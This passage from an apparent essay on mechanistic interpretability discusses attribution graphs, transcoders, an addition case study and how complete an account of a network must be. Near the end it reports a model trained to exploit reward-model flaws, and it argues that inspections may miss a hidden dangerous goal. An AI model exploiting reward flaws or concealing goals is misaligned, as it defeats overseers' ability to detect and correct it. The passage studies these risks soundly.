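where E is the average over a large body of text. The connections of the game feature then made much more sense. But some extremely small weights became important merely because the features often occur together, so the adjustment does more than remove noise. It also fails where one feature suppresses another. Suppose that k is 1 for a familiar name and 0 otherwise, and that a simplified "can't answer" feature has the activation ReLU(1 − 2k). The weight of −2 is the whole mechanism. But the two features are never active together, so the average of their product is 0 and so is the adjusted weight. The better one feature is at suppressing another, the more likely this method is to discard the connection.

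Averaging over many runs does not solve the problem either. The J-lens picks out directions by their average effect on a model's words, which gives some information about the model in general, but an average effect can be very different from the effect on any particular input. In the XOR network, raising a always changes the output, but the average effect is 0 because the effects for the two values of b cancel.

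A global account would also need features that keep their roles from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. A larger dictionary reduces the error in each graph but makes it harder to recognise the same mechanism in two graphs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the amount of generalisation they have found as a lower bound.

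### Addition as a partial success

The best global result is for adding two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such problems, so the researchers could record exactly how each feature responds to all of them. They removed most of the interference by considering only features active on at least ten problems. The remaining weights largely made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

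They could also explain why the intermediate features exist. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately computes f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y) + c, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

If the feature for "the sum is 5" has a threshold of zero and is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so the model needs an intermediate step, such as a feature for particular pairs of final digits. The same argument shows why no single ReLU unit can compute XOR, since a unit active for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also be active for (0, 0) or (1, 1). Unlike an attribution graph, this explanation doesn't depend on any particular run.

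This improves on a graph for one prompt in coverage, but it still has limits. The weights leave out connections through attention, which must first bring the two numbers together. The researchers also found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied only on examples from ordinary text. For instance, they had mistaken a feature for 6 + 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. They could correct such mistakes because they could test every addition problem. Nobody can list every request that a user might regard as harmful, so similar mistakes about features for refusing requests would be much harder to catch.

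### The size of what has been explained

Rabiza gauges how much remains to be explained by comparing the systems researchers have explained with those in use. The curve study covered ten neurons and the layers leading up to them, and Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer model. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters.

This comparison now needs updating. Haiku was a commercial product when Lindsey and colleagues studied it, and their transcoder has several thousand times as many features as the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues. The J-space study used a later and larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. The free software library *circuit-tracer*, available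 on PyPI, computes such graphs for any model that already has trained transcoders, and lets users test the graphs by intervening on the model.

The computing required is still an obstacle, though probably not the main one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. One with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,844 hours. The larger run needs 18 times as much computing for a model 4.5 times as large, partly because it also uses more features and more data.

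The size of the model studied and the amount of it explained are different quantities, which Rabiza's comparison brings out less clearly. The curve circuit is a tiny part of a small network, but researchers can describe how it works for any image. The graphs for Haiku come from a far larger network, and each describes one response. Researchers can now apply these methods to models that people use, which was in doubt when the examples were toy models, but they haven't necessarily explained a larger share of any model.

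### How complete an account has to be

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's leading groups, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires an account of the whole network, while a practical goal may require an account of only a small part.

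The first half is close to Creel's reason for wanting a map, which was that collecting traces does not let anyone predict how a system will treat new inputs. But it may be too strict. Creel notes that the output of some computations cannot be predicted without carrying them out. Someone could know how every part of such a program works and still have to run it to find out what it will do. It seems fairer to require that an account identify which parts and relations would matter for any input, even if working out the answer takes as long as running the network.

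Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish asking why a model made a particular decision from asking how it solves a general class of problems. They assign the second question to mechanistic interpretability, and say the field still has "considerable distance to cover" before it meets most of its goals. Attribution graphs, which appeared two months later, use the field's tools, but a single graph explains one particular decision. The study of addition does explain how a model solves a general class of problems, though a narrow one.

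Strict mechanists want an explanation to include every causally relevant part. No attribution graph could meet that standard, because an error term is only a placeholder, but the standard is too strict to be useful here, since it would also exclude most explanations in biology. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope for a theory that would predict broad statistics of training and of learned representations. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they similarly say that this theory should not aim to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world. But a map can leave out most streets and still cover the whole country, whereas an attribution graph follows one route in detail. The need to simplify therefore does not excuse the graph's lack of coverage.

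### When part of the network is enough

Creel accepts partial transparency where it serves a particular goal, so a defender of attribution graphs can reply that nobody needs an account of every input. This is correct for some goals. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for poems followed by a second poem about the task. The graph for a response with a second poem included features that represent the flaws, and suppressing them reduced the probability of that poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. This explains a good part of why the model wrote the second poem, even without an account of the rest of the network.

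The reply fails when the goal is to show that something is absent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an inspection would reveal such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They say that their method might well miss the computation that matters for safety, and that a failure to find problems should change one's opinion of a model only slightly.
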